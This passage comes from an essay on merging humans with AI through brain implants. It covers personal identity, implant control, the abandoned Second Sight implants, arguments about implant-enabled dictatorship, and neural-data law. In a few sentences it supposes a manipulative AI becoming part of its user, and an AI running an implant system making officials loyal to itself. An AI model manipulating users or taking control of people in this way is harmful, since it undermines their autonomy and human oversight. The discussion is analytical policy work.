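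Parfit denied that there must be an answer to whether the person would survive. Ralph Weir's *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) illustrates the issue with a "hemisphere upgrade", in which powerful silicon circuits replace half of someone's brain. The patient naturally supposes that either they will wake up or somebody else will. Parfit thought this could be true only if people had something like indivisible souls, for which he saw no good evidence. Without souls, a person's survival consists only in physical and psychological continuity, which come in degrees. Parfit imagined operations that replace 30, 50 or 70 per cent of someone's cells with exact duplicates. It is hard to believe that a few extra cells make the difference between a survivor and a replica, and if they did, nobody could discover where the line was. People who knew how much continuity remained would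 know everything that had happened, and would only have to decide whether to call it survival.

Parfit also concluded that people have reason to care about continuity itself rather than identity. Suppose a single upload would be as good as ordinary survival. Making a second upload at the same time can't make the outcome as bad as death, even though the rule against branching implies that the person no longer exists. As Weir explains, Parfit thought that continuity deserved less concern than people usually have for their own survival, and less still as it weakened.

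Someone deciding whether to merge can't rely on expert agreement. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 per cent favoured a psychological account of personal identity, 17 per cent a biological one and 12 per cent the view that identity is a further fact beyond both. The survey also asked about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Of the philosophers, 38 per cent considered this survival and 31 per cent considered it death.

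### The argument from an unbroken path

The philosopher Susan Schneider applies these theories to merging in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*. She warns that people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it. She mainly criticizes patternism, a version of the psychological view that Kurzweil accepts. Patternists think a person is the pattern of computation in their brain, which can persist while its material changes, like the shape of water flowing past a rock.

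She tests this on Jake Sullivan, the hero of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. He expects to wake up cured, but he climbs out of the scanner in his old body, still dying, while the android takes over his life. Both have Jake's pattern, so patternism implies that both are Jake. But there are two of them, so having Jake's pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake.

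Schneider's remedy is to require spatiotemporal continuity, which means a person must follow an unbroken path through space and time. Jake walked into the laboratory, walked out and flew to exile on the Moon. For the android to be Jake, Jake would have had to jump instantly from the scanner to another place. The man on the Moon is therefore Jake, and the android is an impostor. A customer whose original body did not survive the scan would be dead.

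That last step depends on the premise about continuity. The case of the two Jakes shows that sharing Jake's pattern is not enough to be Jake, but a patternist could reply that, under the rule against branching, the android would be Jake if the original were gone. The continuity premise rules this out by requiring an unbroken path. Schneider supports the premise mainly by pointing out how bizarre the jump would be. Olson's view gives a deeper reason, because if people are material things, an android that contains none of Jake's matter can't be Jake.

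The premise is plausible, but it counts only against copying. A woman who receives an implant leaves the hospital on the same unbroken path as any other patient. Schneider has a different worry about additions. In *The Future of the Mind*, she imagines someone who gets a chip to improve working memory, years later another to connect to the internet, and then one enhancement after another. She asks at what point they would stop being themselves. If a person's pattern is essential to them, enough additions might destroy it. This argument depends on a limit to how much change a person can survive, and a principled limit is hard to find.

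### Replacing a brain a little at a time

Schneider also raises the possibility that chips can't support consciousness. If they can't, someone who replaced the brain areas responsible for consciousness with chips would become what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing.

Chalmers tries to answer whether the person would survive by imagining a slow version of uploading. Tiny machines attach themselves to neurons, learn to reproduce what each one does, and take its place. The person goes on behaving normally and saying that they are conscious. If their experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded, they might be seeing in black and white while sincerely describing a colourful sunset. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that the person would stay conscious. The argument is strong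 if machines could duplicate everything relevant that a neuron does, which he assumes.

He then argues that the person would also survive. Suppose surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month, and call him Dave₁ after one month, Dave₂ after two, and so on. If each change leaves the same person, then

Dave = Dave₁ = Dave₂ = … = Dave₁₀₀

and the man with a wholly artificial brain is Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to say that one of the steps killed him, or that he died by degrees. Even Parfit (1987), who denied that such questions always have answers, thought that he would clearly survive the replacement of one per cent of his cells. The steps can also be much smaller. With 86 billion neurons, 100 months of steady work would mean about 330 replacements a second, and people already lose neurons in everyday life without dying.

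Weir objects that a safe first step doesn't make the later ones safe. He thinks he could survive if a Lego brick replaced one per cent of his brain, since people survive comparable injuries, but not if his whole brain were Lego. Unlike Lego, Dave's circuits work, but Weir replies that this matters only if preserving a brain's functions preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. There would be conscious experience throughout, but it might be Dave's at the start and a new mind's by the end. Dave's family would be convinced that he had survived, but a good enough replica would convince them too.

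These objections show that the argument isn't a proof, but they give no positive reason to think that Dave dies. The strongest reason would be that people depend on living tissue as such, but those who think he survives can fairly ask what the tissue contributed beyond its function. Olson, who rejects uploading, concedes that the gradual kind largely avoids the problems about copies, because there is never a second Dave. Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is survival, but would hesitate to undergo a procedure that destroyed his brain and ran a copy.

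### Notebooks as parts of a mind

Adding a computer to a brain raises the question of whether the computer becomes part of the person. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that even objects outside the skull can be part of a person. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art and remembers that it is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks up the address in his notebook. He relies on the entry just as Inga relies on her memory, so Clark and Chalmers say that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, as she did before she recalled it.

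Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because he relies on it constantly, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically and consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it. They are unsure whether that past acceptance is necessary. They conclude that the notebook is also part of Otto himself.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, people can grow by addition, which is the best support for Musk's claim that an implanted AI would be part of its user. But their argument weakens his case for a faster link, because it implies that a phone could already be part of its owner. They consider the objection that Inga has a high-bandwidth connection to her memory and Otto doesn't. They reply that a woman with a poor connection to her own memory would still have beliefs, though she might think less efficiently.

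A superhuman AI would also reach conclusions that its user had never accepted. If something can be part of a person without such past acceptance, a manipulative AI becomes part of its victim as soon as the victim relies on it and trusts it without question. Clark and Chalmers allow that in a very close couple, one partner's beliefs can serve as the other's memory. The partners are still two people, so an AI could also take part in someone's thinking while remaining a separate person or thing.

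### One patient under each view

Suppose engineers replace Ruth's neurons with artificial ones, one at a time, inside her skull. They then connect her to an AI that runs 1,000 times faster than her brain and holds 99 times as much information. The table compares her prospects with those of someone who chooses a copy, assuming that artificial neurons can be conscious.

| What survival requires | Copy, with the original destroyed | Neurons replaced one by one | Large, fast AI then added |
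|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity without branching | Survives | Survives | Survives if her mind still largely shapes the result |
| The same pattern on an unbroken path | Dies | Survives | Dies if the pattern changes too much |
| The same living animal | Dies | Probably survives, with an artificial organ | Survives, with a machine attached |
| The same biological brain | Dies | Dies at some unclear point | Already dead |
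| Nothing further, because identity is not what matters | Keeps what matters | Keeps what matters | Keeps less as the connections weaken |

Views differ on whether a person would survive the replacement of her brain because they disagree about whether matter or organisation is essential. If Ruth is an animal, she might survive with an artificial brain as she would with an artificial heart, provided that it kept the rest of her alive. If she is her brain tissue, she stops existing once enough of it has been replaced. The psychological view gives her a better chance of surviving, but only while there is one of her. Engineers could copy a wholly artificial brain, which would bring back the problem of branching.

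Views that had agreed give different answers once AI is added. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete change of mental architecture if each stage were reasonably continuous with the one before. If each upgrade preserves 95 per cent of the direct connections to Ruth's original mind, about 8 per cent (0.95⁵⁰) remain after 50 upgrades. Each stage is still continuous with the one before, so Ruth has survived by Chalmers's standard, but on Parfit's view she has lost most of what she had reason to care about.

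Perhaps Ruth would lose nothing, and the AI would only add new knowledge to her old memories. Adults know far more than they did at eight, and nobody thinks growing up kills a child. But children learn from their own experience, whereas the AI would come with beliefs and aims that a company had trained into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition requires the later person's mental states to exist in large part because of the earlier person's. If the joined system thinks as it does mostly because of the company's training, it may not be Ruth, even if her memories are intact. The connection is much stronger if the AI learned its aims from her. The seventh premise therefore depends partly on the sixth.

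Ruth survives the merger most easily on the animal view, but this gives the argument little support. The premise requires that Ruth be the one who decides, and she could be alive and well while the machine attached to her did nearly all the thinking.

### What patients say about themselves

Nobody has had their neurons replaced one by one, but many people live with devices that stimulate their brains, and some say they no longer feel like themselves. In 2006, Michael Schüpbach and colleagues described 29 people who had received deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Their movement had improved greatly, yet 19 of them felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. In 2017, Sanneke de Haan and colleagues published interviews with 18 people who had received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, some of whom felt it had made them *more* themselves.

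A device that only reads from the brain can also come to feel like part of its user. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed people from an Australian trial of an implant that warned of epileptic seizures. One woman said the device had become part of her, and that she lost herself when she had to have it removed. It had shown her little more than whether her risk of a seizure was high or low, so a feeling of having merged evidently doesn't require much bandwidth.

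Gilbert has also criticised broader claims about brain stimulation and personality. In 2018, he and two colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that the ethical debate rested on very few studies of patients. Parkinson's disease can itself change mood and character. Doctors often reduce patients' medication after surgery, and people who recover after years of illness may have to renegotiate their marriages and jobs. Researchers can't separate these causes from the effects of stimulation by interviewing patients without a comparison group.

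The evidence that a brain implant changes someone is stronger when the change comes and goes as the device is turned on and off. In 2004, Dutch doctors described a man with Parkinson's disease who was manic when his stimulator was on and severely disabled when it was off. While it was off, he chose to have it turned back on and live in a psychiatric hospital. The case shows how much a device can alter someone, but his choice made sense only if he expected to be the same person while manic.

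Reports like these describe what sort of person someone is, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from whether they still exist. They are a good reason to expect that merging could change people in ways they would regret, but they can't establish that a merged person has survived, because, as Parfit points out, a replica would also believe it was the original. A device that writes to the brain might even produce the feeling of being the same person directly.

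### If the successor is someone else

Weir argues that people who hope to live on through such technology rely on two incompatible ideas. They want to survive because they think survival is a deep, all-or-nothing fact, yet they expect to survive because they think a person is just a pattern. If survival is a deep fact beyond the pattern, nobody knows which procedures preserve it, and if it is only the continuation of a pattern, they may have less reason to want it than they supposed.

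The philosopher Ernest Sosa replies to the second half of this argument. He says that someone who loves cubes and learns that they are just solids with six square faces should start valuing such solids, and that people who learn what survival consists in should likewise value that. Weir compares survival to amethyst, which someone might prize for its supposed magical power to prevent drunkenness. They could reasonably lose interest on learning that it is ordinary violet quartz. Which comparison fits depends on why a person wanted to survive. A mother who wants to see her children grow up may not care whether her survival is a deep fact, so long as someone with her memories and her love for them is there.

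Even she would have reason to change as little as possible. Weir recommends modest enhancements on either view of identity, and Kitamura associates less added tissue with less risk to identity. That advice conflicts with the fifth premise, because the merger a person is most likely to survive, a small one that leaves the brain in charge, is also the least likely to keep pace with AI working alone.

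An advocate of merging could give up on personal survival and try to preserve human values instead. The joined system might still love music, keep promises and care about other people, even if it was not the same person as anyone who had lived before. Bostrom, whom Weir quotes, suggests that people might be satisfied if some aspects of themselves survived and flourished. That is a reasonable hope, similar to the one many parents have for their children. But Musk and Altman offer merging as a way for people alive now to avoid being left behind, and a successor that only shared their values would not save them. A separate AI with those values could carry them on just as well, without anyone needing brain surgery.

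## Who would control the joined system

The eighth premise is that the people who have merged, rather than the owners of the hardware, software and data centres, hold the resulting power. Musk's case depends on this, because one danger he wants to avoid is a small group monopolising AI. If the manufacturer controls the machine in someone's head, a small group still has that power and has also gained access to people's brains.

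### The user, the manufacturer, the AI supplier and the state

Someone has to recalibrate an implant's decoder as the recordings drift, fix its software and replace broken parts. A superhuman AI would also need a data centre. Each of these needs gives someone other than the user a way to change what the device does.

| Who | What they can do | What restrains them |
|---|---|---|
| User | Switch the device off, refuse an update, choose what to connect it to | Losing whatever the device provided |
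| Manufacturer | Change the decoder, keep recordings, block rival software, end support | Regulators, contracts and reputation |
| AI supplier | Change or withdraw the model, filter its answers, raise the price | Competition, if the user can switch |
| State | Demand recordings, order changes to the software, ban devices or require them | Courts and elections, where they work |

The user's main power is to switch the device off. Noland Arbaugh could stop using his implant and be roughly where he was before the operation. Someone who had relied on a machine for years to remember and reason would lose much more. The manufacturer would know this, so the user's threat to switch the device off would become less credible the longer the merger lasted.

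A user who left would also lose software they could not rebuild. Neuralink trained its encoders on recordings from many people, so a departing user might be able to take their own recordings but not the encoder. Companies have good reasons to keep collecting such data, which an OECD paper describes as increasingly valuable for research, product development and personalisation, according to LaCasse in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*.

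An AI supplier could influence users in ways that are harder to notice. Suppose a brain signal fits what the user wants ten times as well as it fits the alternative, and the AI starts out treating the two as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, it gives the right option a probability of 10 ÷ 11, or 91 per cent. If the supplier sets the AI to start out treating the alternative as three times as likely, that probability falls to 10 ÷ 13, or 77 per cent. When the signal fits both options equally well, as it might with a half-formed idea, the same change lowers the probability from 50 per cent to 25. The supplier therefore has the most influence over unfinished thoughts, which are the ones a merger is supposed to capture.

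The state can put pressure on every other party in the table. It could order a manufacturer to hand over recordings or install an update, but it is also the only party that can force a manufacturer to keep its promises to users.

Users would have more control if the software ran in their own homes, as the Davis speech decoder does. A joined person could run a freely available AI model on their own computer, but it would be weaker than the models in large data centres. The eighth premise is therefore in tension with the fifth, because the more powerful the machine half has to be, the more of it would run in somebody else's data centre.

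### Companies run by Altman and Musk

The two best-known advocates of merging each help to run both an AI company and a brain-interface company. Altman is chief executive of OpenAI and a co-founder of Merge Labs, which raised $252 million in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers*, 2026). OpenAI said it was investing in the round but did not say how much, and it described Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity".

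OpenAI also expects brain interfaces to need "AI operating systems" that interpret what users intend and adapt to each user. It has not said that it will supply one for Merge. If it did, OpenAI would both own part of the device maker and provide the program that interprets what users mean. Users who distrusted Merge could not rely on OpenAI as an independent check, because Altman would have an interest in both companies.

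Musk is chief executive of Neuralink and SpaceX, which remain separate companies. Early in 2026, SpaceX merged with xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. SpaceX also owns the social network X, according to AP's *From rockets to brain implants* (2026). Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* that the AI business took the name SpaceXAI that July. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, but Musk still runs it.

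Bradford Smith, a Neuralink user with ALS, drafts his replies on X with Grok. One of Musk's companies makes the implant he uses to move his cursor, and another owns both Grok and X. There is no sign that anyone has interfered with his messages, and he can choose another chatbot. But if Musk wanted to influence what such users wrote, he would not need an independent company's cooperation.

Synchron, Paradromics and several Chinese companies also make implants. This competition gives patients some protection, mainly before surgery, when they can compare manufacturers. Changing manufacturer afterwards could mean another brain operation.

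### Second Sight's abandoned implants

The American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implant, the Argus II, while people still had it in their eyes. Regulators had approved the device in Europe in 2011 and in the United States in 2013. A camera in a pair of glasses sent video to a processing unit, which reduced it to a pattern of 60 points and passed it to electrodes in the eye. More than 350 blind people received the implant, according to Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022). The picture was crude, but it helped Terry Byland, who has an implant in each eye, stay between the painted lines when he crossed a street.

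In 2018 the company began testing Orion, an implant for the visual cortex that could help more kinds of patients. In July 2019 it wrote to tell Argus users that it would stop making their device but would keep the same level of support. Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* reports that in March 2020 the company ran short of money, laid off more than 80 of its 108 employees and stopped offering upgrades. It did not tell its users. Ross Doerr, who was expecting new software to improve his sight, found out when he phoned his therapist and learned that she had lost her job.

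When one user's processing unit shattered that November, he had to appeal to the public to find a refurbished one. Doerr could not find out whether he could safely have an MRI scan, which his doctor wanted in order to check for a brain tumour. The company later said it had a limited stock of external parts and was still advising doctors. Nobody could repair the part inside the eye. Users could leave it there until it failed, which might cause medical problems, or have a risky operation to remove it.

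Second Sight recovered enough to resume work on its Orion brain implant, and in February 2022 it announced a merger with a company that makes drug implants. The chief executive chosen to lead the combined business promised to try to do right by existing users, but called Second Sight's past "simply not relevant to the new future". He would not commit to a timetable for developing Orion, which five people then had implanted.

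Owning a Second Sight implant gave users little power over it, because only the manufacturer could supply the parts and knowledge to keep it running. Doerr said lifetime support means "the life of the company making the promise". No one at Second Sight set out to control its customers, and Byland said the staff had tried their best until the funding ran out. Some implants would have failed whoever controlled them. Barbara Campbell's stopped working in a New York subway station in 2013, when the company was still selling the device.

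Losing a device that takes part in thinking could be worse. The Australian woman who said she lost herself when surgeons removed her seizure-warning implant had to give it up because its maker, NeuroVista, had run out of money.

Governments could require companies to set aside money for repairs and to publish their designs and software if they withdrew. These rules would have helped Second Sight's users a great deal, because most of them needed only an Argus that kept working. They would do less for someone who had merged to keep up with AI. If the best AI doubled in capability every year, a joined person whose machine received no upgrades would have an eighth of the leading capability after three years. To stay competitive, that person would still need upgrades from the companies that made the new models.

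### The argument that implants could make dictatorship permanent

A government could do far more damage than a failing company. Rafferty (2020) argued in *A new x-risk factor*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that brain interfaces could make a dictatorship permanent. He considers this an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Rafferty (2021) developed the argument in the *Journal of Futures Studies*.

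Dictators can watch what people do, but they can't tell which seemingly loyal officials are waiting for a chance to defect. Implants that read emotions and attitudes would expose those officials. Implants that write to the brain could then cause pain when someone had a disloyal thought, or suppress anger at the government so that the thought never formed. Companies would have a commercial reason to record users' brain activity, and Rafferty points out that even democratic governments often requisition data from technology companies.

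A regime with these powers need not fear revolt, and nuclear weapons would deter invasion. Rafferty concludes that countries could still fall into dictatorship but could no longer get out. Suppose 0.5 per cent of free countries become dictatorships each year and 2 per cent of dictatorships become free. The share of free countries then settles at

2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 80 per cent

If implants made escape impossible, the share of free countries would fall towards zero. If every country started free, about 61 per cent would still be free after one century and 8 per cent after five.

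Rafferty estimated the chance that this would happen to the whole world within 100 years by multiplying five probabilities.

| Step | Cautious estimate | Less cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone develops the technology and it becomes popular | 70% | 85% |
| Some governments use it to control their populations | 30% | 70% |
| Such regimes spread across the world | 5% | 10% |
| They reach practically everyone | 90% | 95% |
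| They last indefinitely | 90% | 95% |
| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% |

The cautious total is more than eight times the philosopher Toby Ord's 0.1 per cent estimate for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the same period. Rafferty is only moderately confident that his figures are right to within a factor of ten. Even in his cautious estimate, he gives the technology a 70 per cent chance. He bases this partly on a 2011 survey in which 86 per cent of researchers expected some kind of BCI for healthy people to be on sale within ten years. A headset that measures brain waves would count as such a BCI, but it is very far from a device that can suppress disloyalty.

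Readers of the essay raised several objections. One expected human-level AI to arrive before any device that could read and control thoughts, because developing the device would require slow experiments on living brains. The same reader thought complex ideas would be hard to read because each brain represents them differently. The Texas story decoder supports this, because researchers had to train it separately on each person, with that person's cooperation. Other readers suggested that people might learn to think forbidden thoughts in ways the device didn't recognise, or that a regime would change when its ruler died.

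A different reply was that free countries could use the technology to protect themselves. Soldiers might swear to uphold the constitution while an implant, open to public inspection, confirmed that they meant it. National leaders could also prove that they had no secret weapons programme or AI project, which would make treaties much easier to enforce. This could be a great benefit, but leaders could deliberately avoid learning what their subordinates were doing, and then truthfully deny knowing about it. Governments could also use the same technology to expose dissidents.

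These replies make it unlikely that a government will soon control a whole population through implants, but a dictator may only need to control the ruling elite. One reader argued that uprisings seldom succeed unless part of that elite changes sides, and gave the fall of Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 as an example. If that is right, a regime might secure itself by putting implants in a few thousand generals, police chiefs and ministers. Doctors can already alter patients' moods with deep brain stimulation. A device that crudely detected fear or anger and caused pain could intimidate people without reading their thoughts, even if it was often wrong.

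A dictator who used brain implants to control people would still have to trust whoever ran the system. Its engineers could make the generals loyal to the engineers instead, and an AI that ran the system could make them loyal to the AI. Implants might therefore prevent popular revolts without preventing coups.

### When refusing becomes costly

People might also accept unwanted implants because others had them. Bloomberg Law reports that entrepreneurs and investors anticipate AI so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

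Nobody would have to threaten people to make them get implants. Suppose two lawyers are competing for a promotion worth 100 to each of them. Without implants, they have an equal chance, so each can expect 50 on average. Getting an implant means a loss equivalent to 20 in money, pain and risk, but its user beats a rival without one nine times out of ten. The table shows what one lawyer can expect.

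| | Rival has no implant | Rival has an implant |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer has no implant | 50 | 10 |
| Lawyer has an implant | 70 | 30 |

Whatever the rival does, the lawyer gains 20 by having the operation. If both have it, their chances of promotion are the same as before, but each can expect 30 instead of 50. Both consented, but they would have preferred a rule against implants.

The result changes if implants make the work more valuable. If both lawyers had implants and the prize rose to 150 as a result, each could expect 55, which is more than 50. Competition is therefore most wasteful when the prize is fixed, such as a promotion or a piece of territory.

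Armies face this kind of competition too, and soldiers have less freedom to refuse. The US military has ordered its members to accept vaccines, and a government that believed its enemy had augmented troops might order its own to accept implants. The US military's research arm already funds work on brain interfaces. In one of its programmes, analysts wearing EEG caps reportedly sorted images ten times as fast with no loss of accuracy. If caps can give this advantage, armies will have less reason to demand surgery.

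No implant is known to enhance healthy people, so a race to get implants would be premature. Rivals could still start one if they believed the rumours about each other. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reported in August that employers can already use brain sensors and algorithms to predict when workers are likely to be productive, and that California was moving to regulate neurotechnology.

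People face similar pressure to go to university or own a smartphone, and society doesn't conclude that their consent is worthless. But a graduate can ignore what they learned and a phone's owner can stop using it, while an implant stays in the brain, and keeping pace with AI would mean accepting one upgrade after another. A law against requiring implants at work would help within one country but would do little about pressure from companies and armies in countries without one.

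### Unequal access and the hope of spreading power

In a comment in *Nature*, the Morningside Group, made up of 27 neuroscientists, doctors, ethicists and engineers, warned that brain-computer technology could worsen social inequality and help companies and governments manipulate people, Futurism reported.

Cost alone would exclude most people at first. If an implant and the operation cost $50,000, giving them to a million people would cost $50 billion, which a rich country could afford. Giving them to eight billion people would cost $400 trillion, more than three years of the world's economic output. The first people to get implants might also become richer relative to everyone else. If their incomes grew by 5 per cent a year and other people's by 2 per cent, the ratio between the two groups' incomes would double in about 24 years, and the richer group could spend part of the difference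 on better implants.

Advocates reasonably answer that new technology usually starts out expensive and becomes cheap. Mobile phones were once for executives, and billions of people now own one. Musk's plan relies on brain interfaces becoming cheap in the same way. If everyone had a machine that helped them understand contracts, budgets and political claims, officials and companies would find it harder to deceive them. Poor or badly educated people might gain the most, since they can't pay for expert advice now.

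Billions of people can own a device without controlling it. Nearly all the world's smartphones run operating systems from two companies, Apple and Google, which decide what software to allow in their app stores. Phones have given ordinary people abilities that only governments used to have, but they have also given those two companies a great deal of power over what people can do with their phones. Brain interfaces could easily have the same effects.

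Merging would spread power only if users could change AI suppliers without surgery, move their recordings and decoder to another company, and inspect or refuse whatever the device wrote to their brains. Musk's hope that many augmented people would keep one another in check is plausible under those conditions. On the terms that phone companies now offer, merging would leave power over AI largely with the companies that already have it, and make their customers more dependent on them. An AI adviser on a screen could also spread power, and its user could change suppliers in an afternoon.

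### Laws on brain data and brain stimulation

Governments have begun to legislate, mostly about the data that brain devices collect. Chile was the first, amending its constitution in 2021 to require that science and technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law especially protect brain activity and the information drawn from it.

Chile's Supreme Court applied the country's constitutional amendment on brain data in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, had bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. He needed a paid licence for full access to his own recordings, which the company kept and could use in anonymised form for research. The court held that research on such data required his express consent, ordered Emotiv to delete his data, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The case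 shows that a user can win against a foreign manufacturer, but the headset could only record his brain activity, not alter it.

In the United States, Colorado and California passed laws on neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, says most such laws add neural data to the sensitive data that existing privacy laws cover, and argues that protecting neural data is not enough. Colorado requires companies to get consent before using sensitive data, but counts neural data as sensitive only if they use it, or intend to use it, to identify someone. California lets people limit how companies use their neural data. Its definition excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, so an AI that worked out someone's mood from their typing would not be handling neural data.

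The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explained in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (November 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose handling of neural data is unfair or deceptive. The MIND Act, a bill that three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the commission to study neural data and recommend protections, but would not itself impose them.

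UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, covering both brain stimulation and neural data. It calls for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-medical use on children and young people, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires separate consent for the use of sensitive information, including medical and biometric data. It doesn't mention brain data, and it lets state bodies handle personal information to carry out their duties. The science ministry issued ethics guidelines for brain-interface research in February 2024, but they are not a statute. They call for informed consent and the protection of participants' privacy and autonomy, and they permit work on enhancing attention or memory in healthy people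 only under strict rules and with a clear benefit.

| Rule | Brain data | Writing to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Protected | Limited in principle, by the right to mental integrity |
| The four US state laws | Protected against misuse by companies | Not directly limited |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Protection advised | Limits advised |
| China's privacy law | Probably covered as medical or biometric data | Not directly limited |
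| China's ethics guidelines | Researchers should protect it | Researchers should restrict enhancement |
| The European Union's AI Act | Left mainly to other EU laws | Harmful manipulation by AI banned |

The approval process for medical devices also limits sending signals into the brain, and in the United States it covers later changes that affect safety or effectiveness. But regulators examine whether a device does what its maker claims, and they wouldn't normally review a separate chatbot used through it. An approved implant could still connect its user to an AI that favoured the interests of the AI's owner.

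Since February 2025, the European AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, or are likely to. Its preamble mentions interfaces between machines and brains as a possible means. A device that altered its user's mood to favour one option might break this law, but someone would have to detect the effect and show that it caused significant harm or was likely to. The act exempts systems used only for military or national-security purposes, so it would not stop a government from using implants on its soldiers or secret police.

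The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights offers broader protection. It guarantees everyone the right to hold opinions without interference, with no exception for national security. A government that used implants to suppress dissent would violate it. But the covenant binds only countries that have ratified it, which China has not, and it relies mainly on governments to enforce it against themselves.
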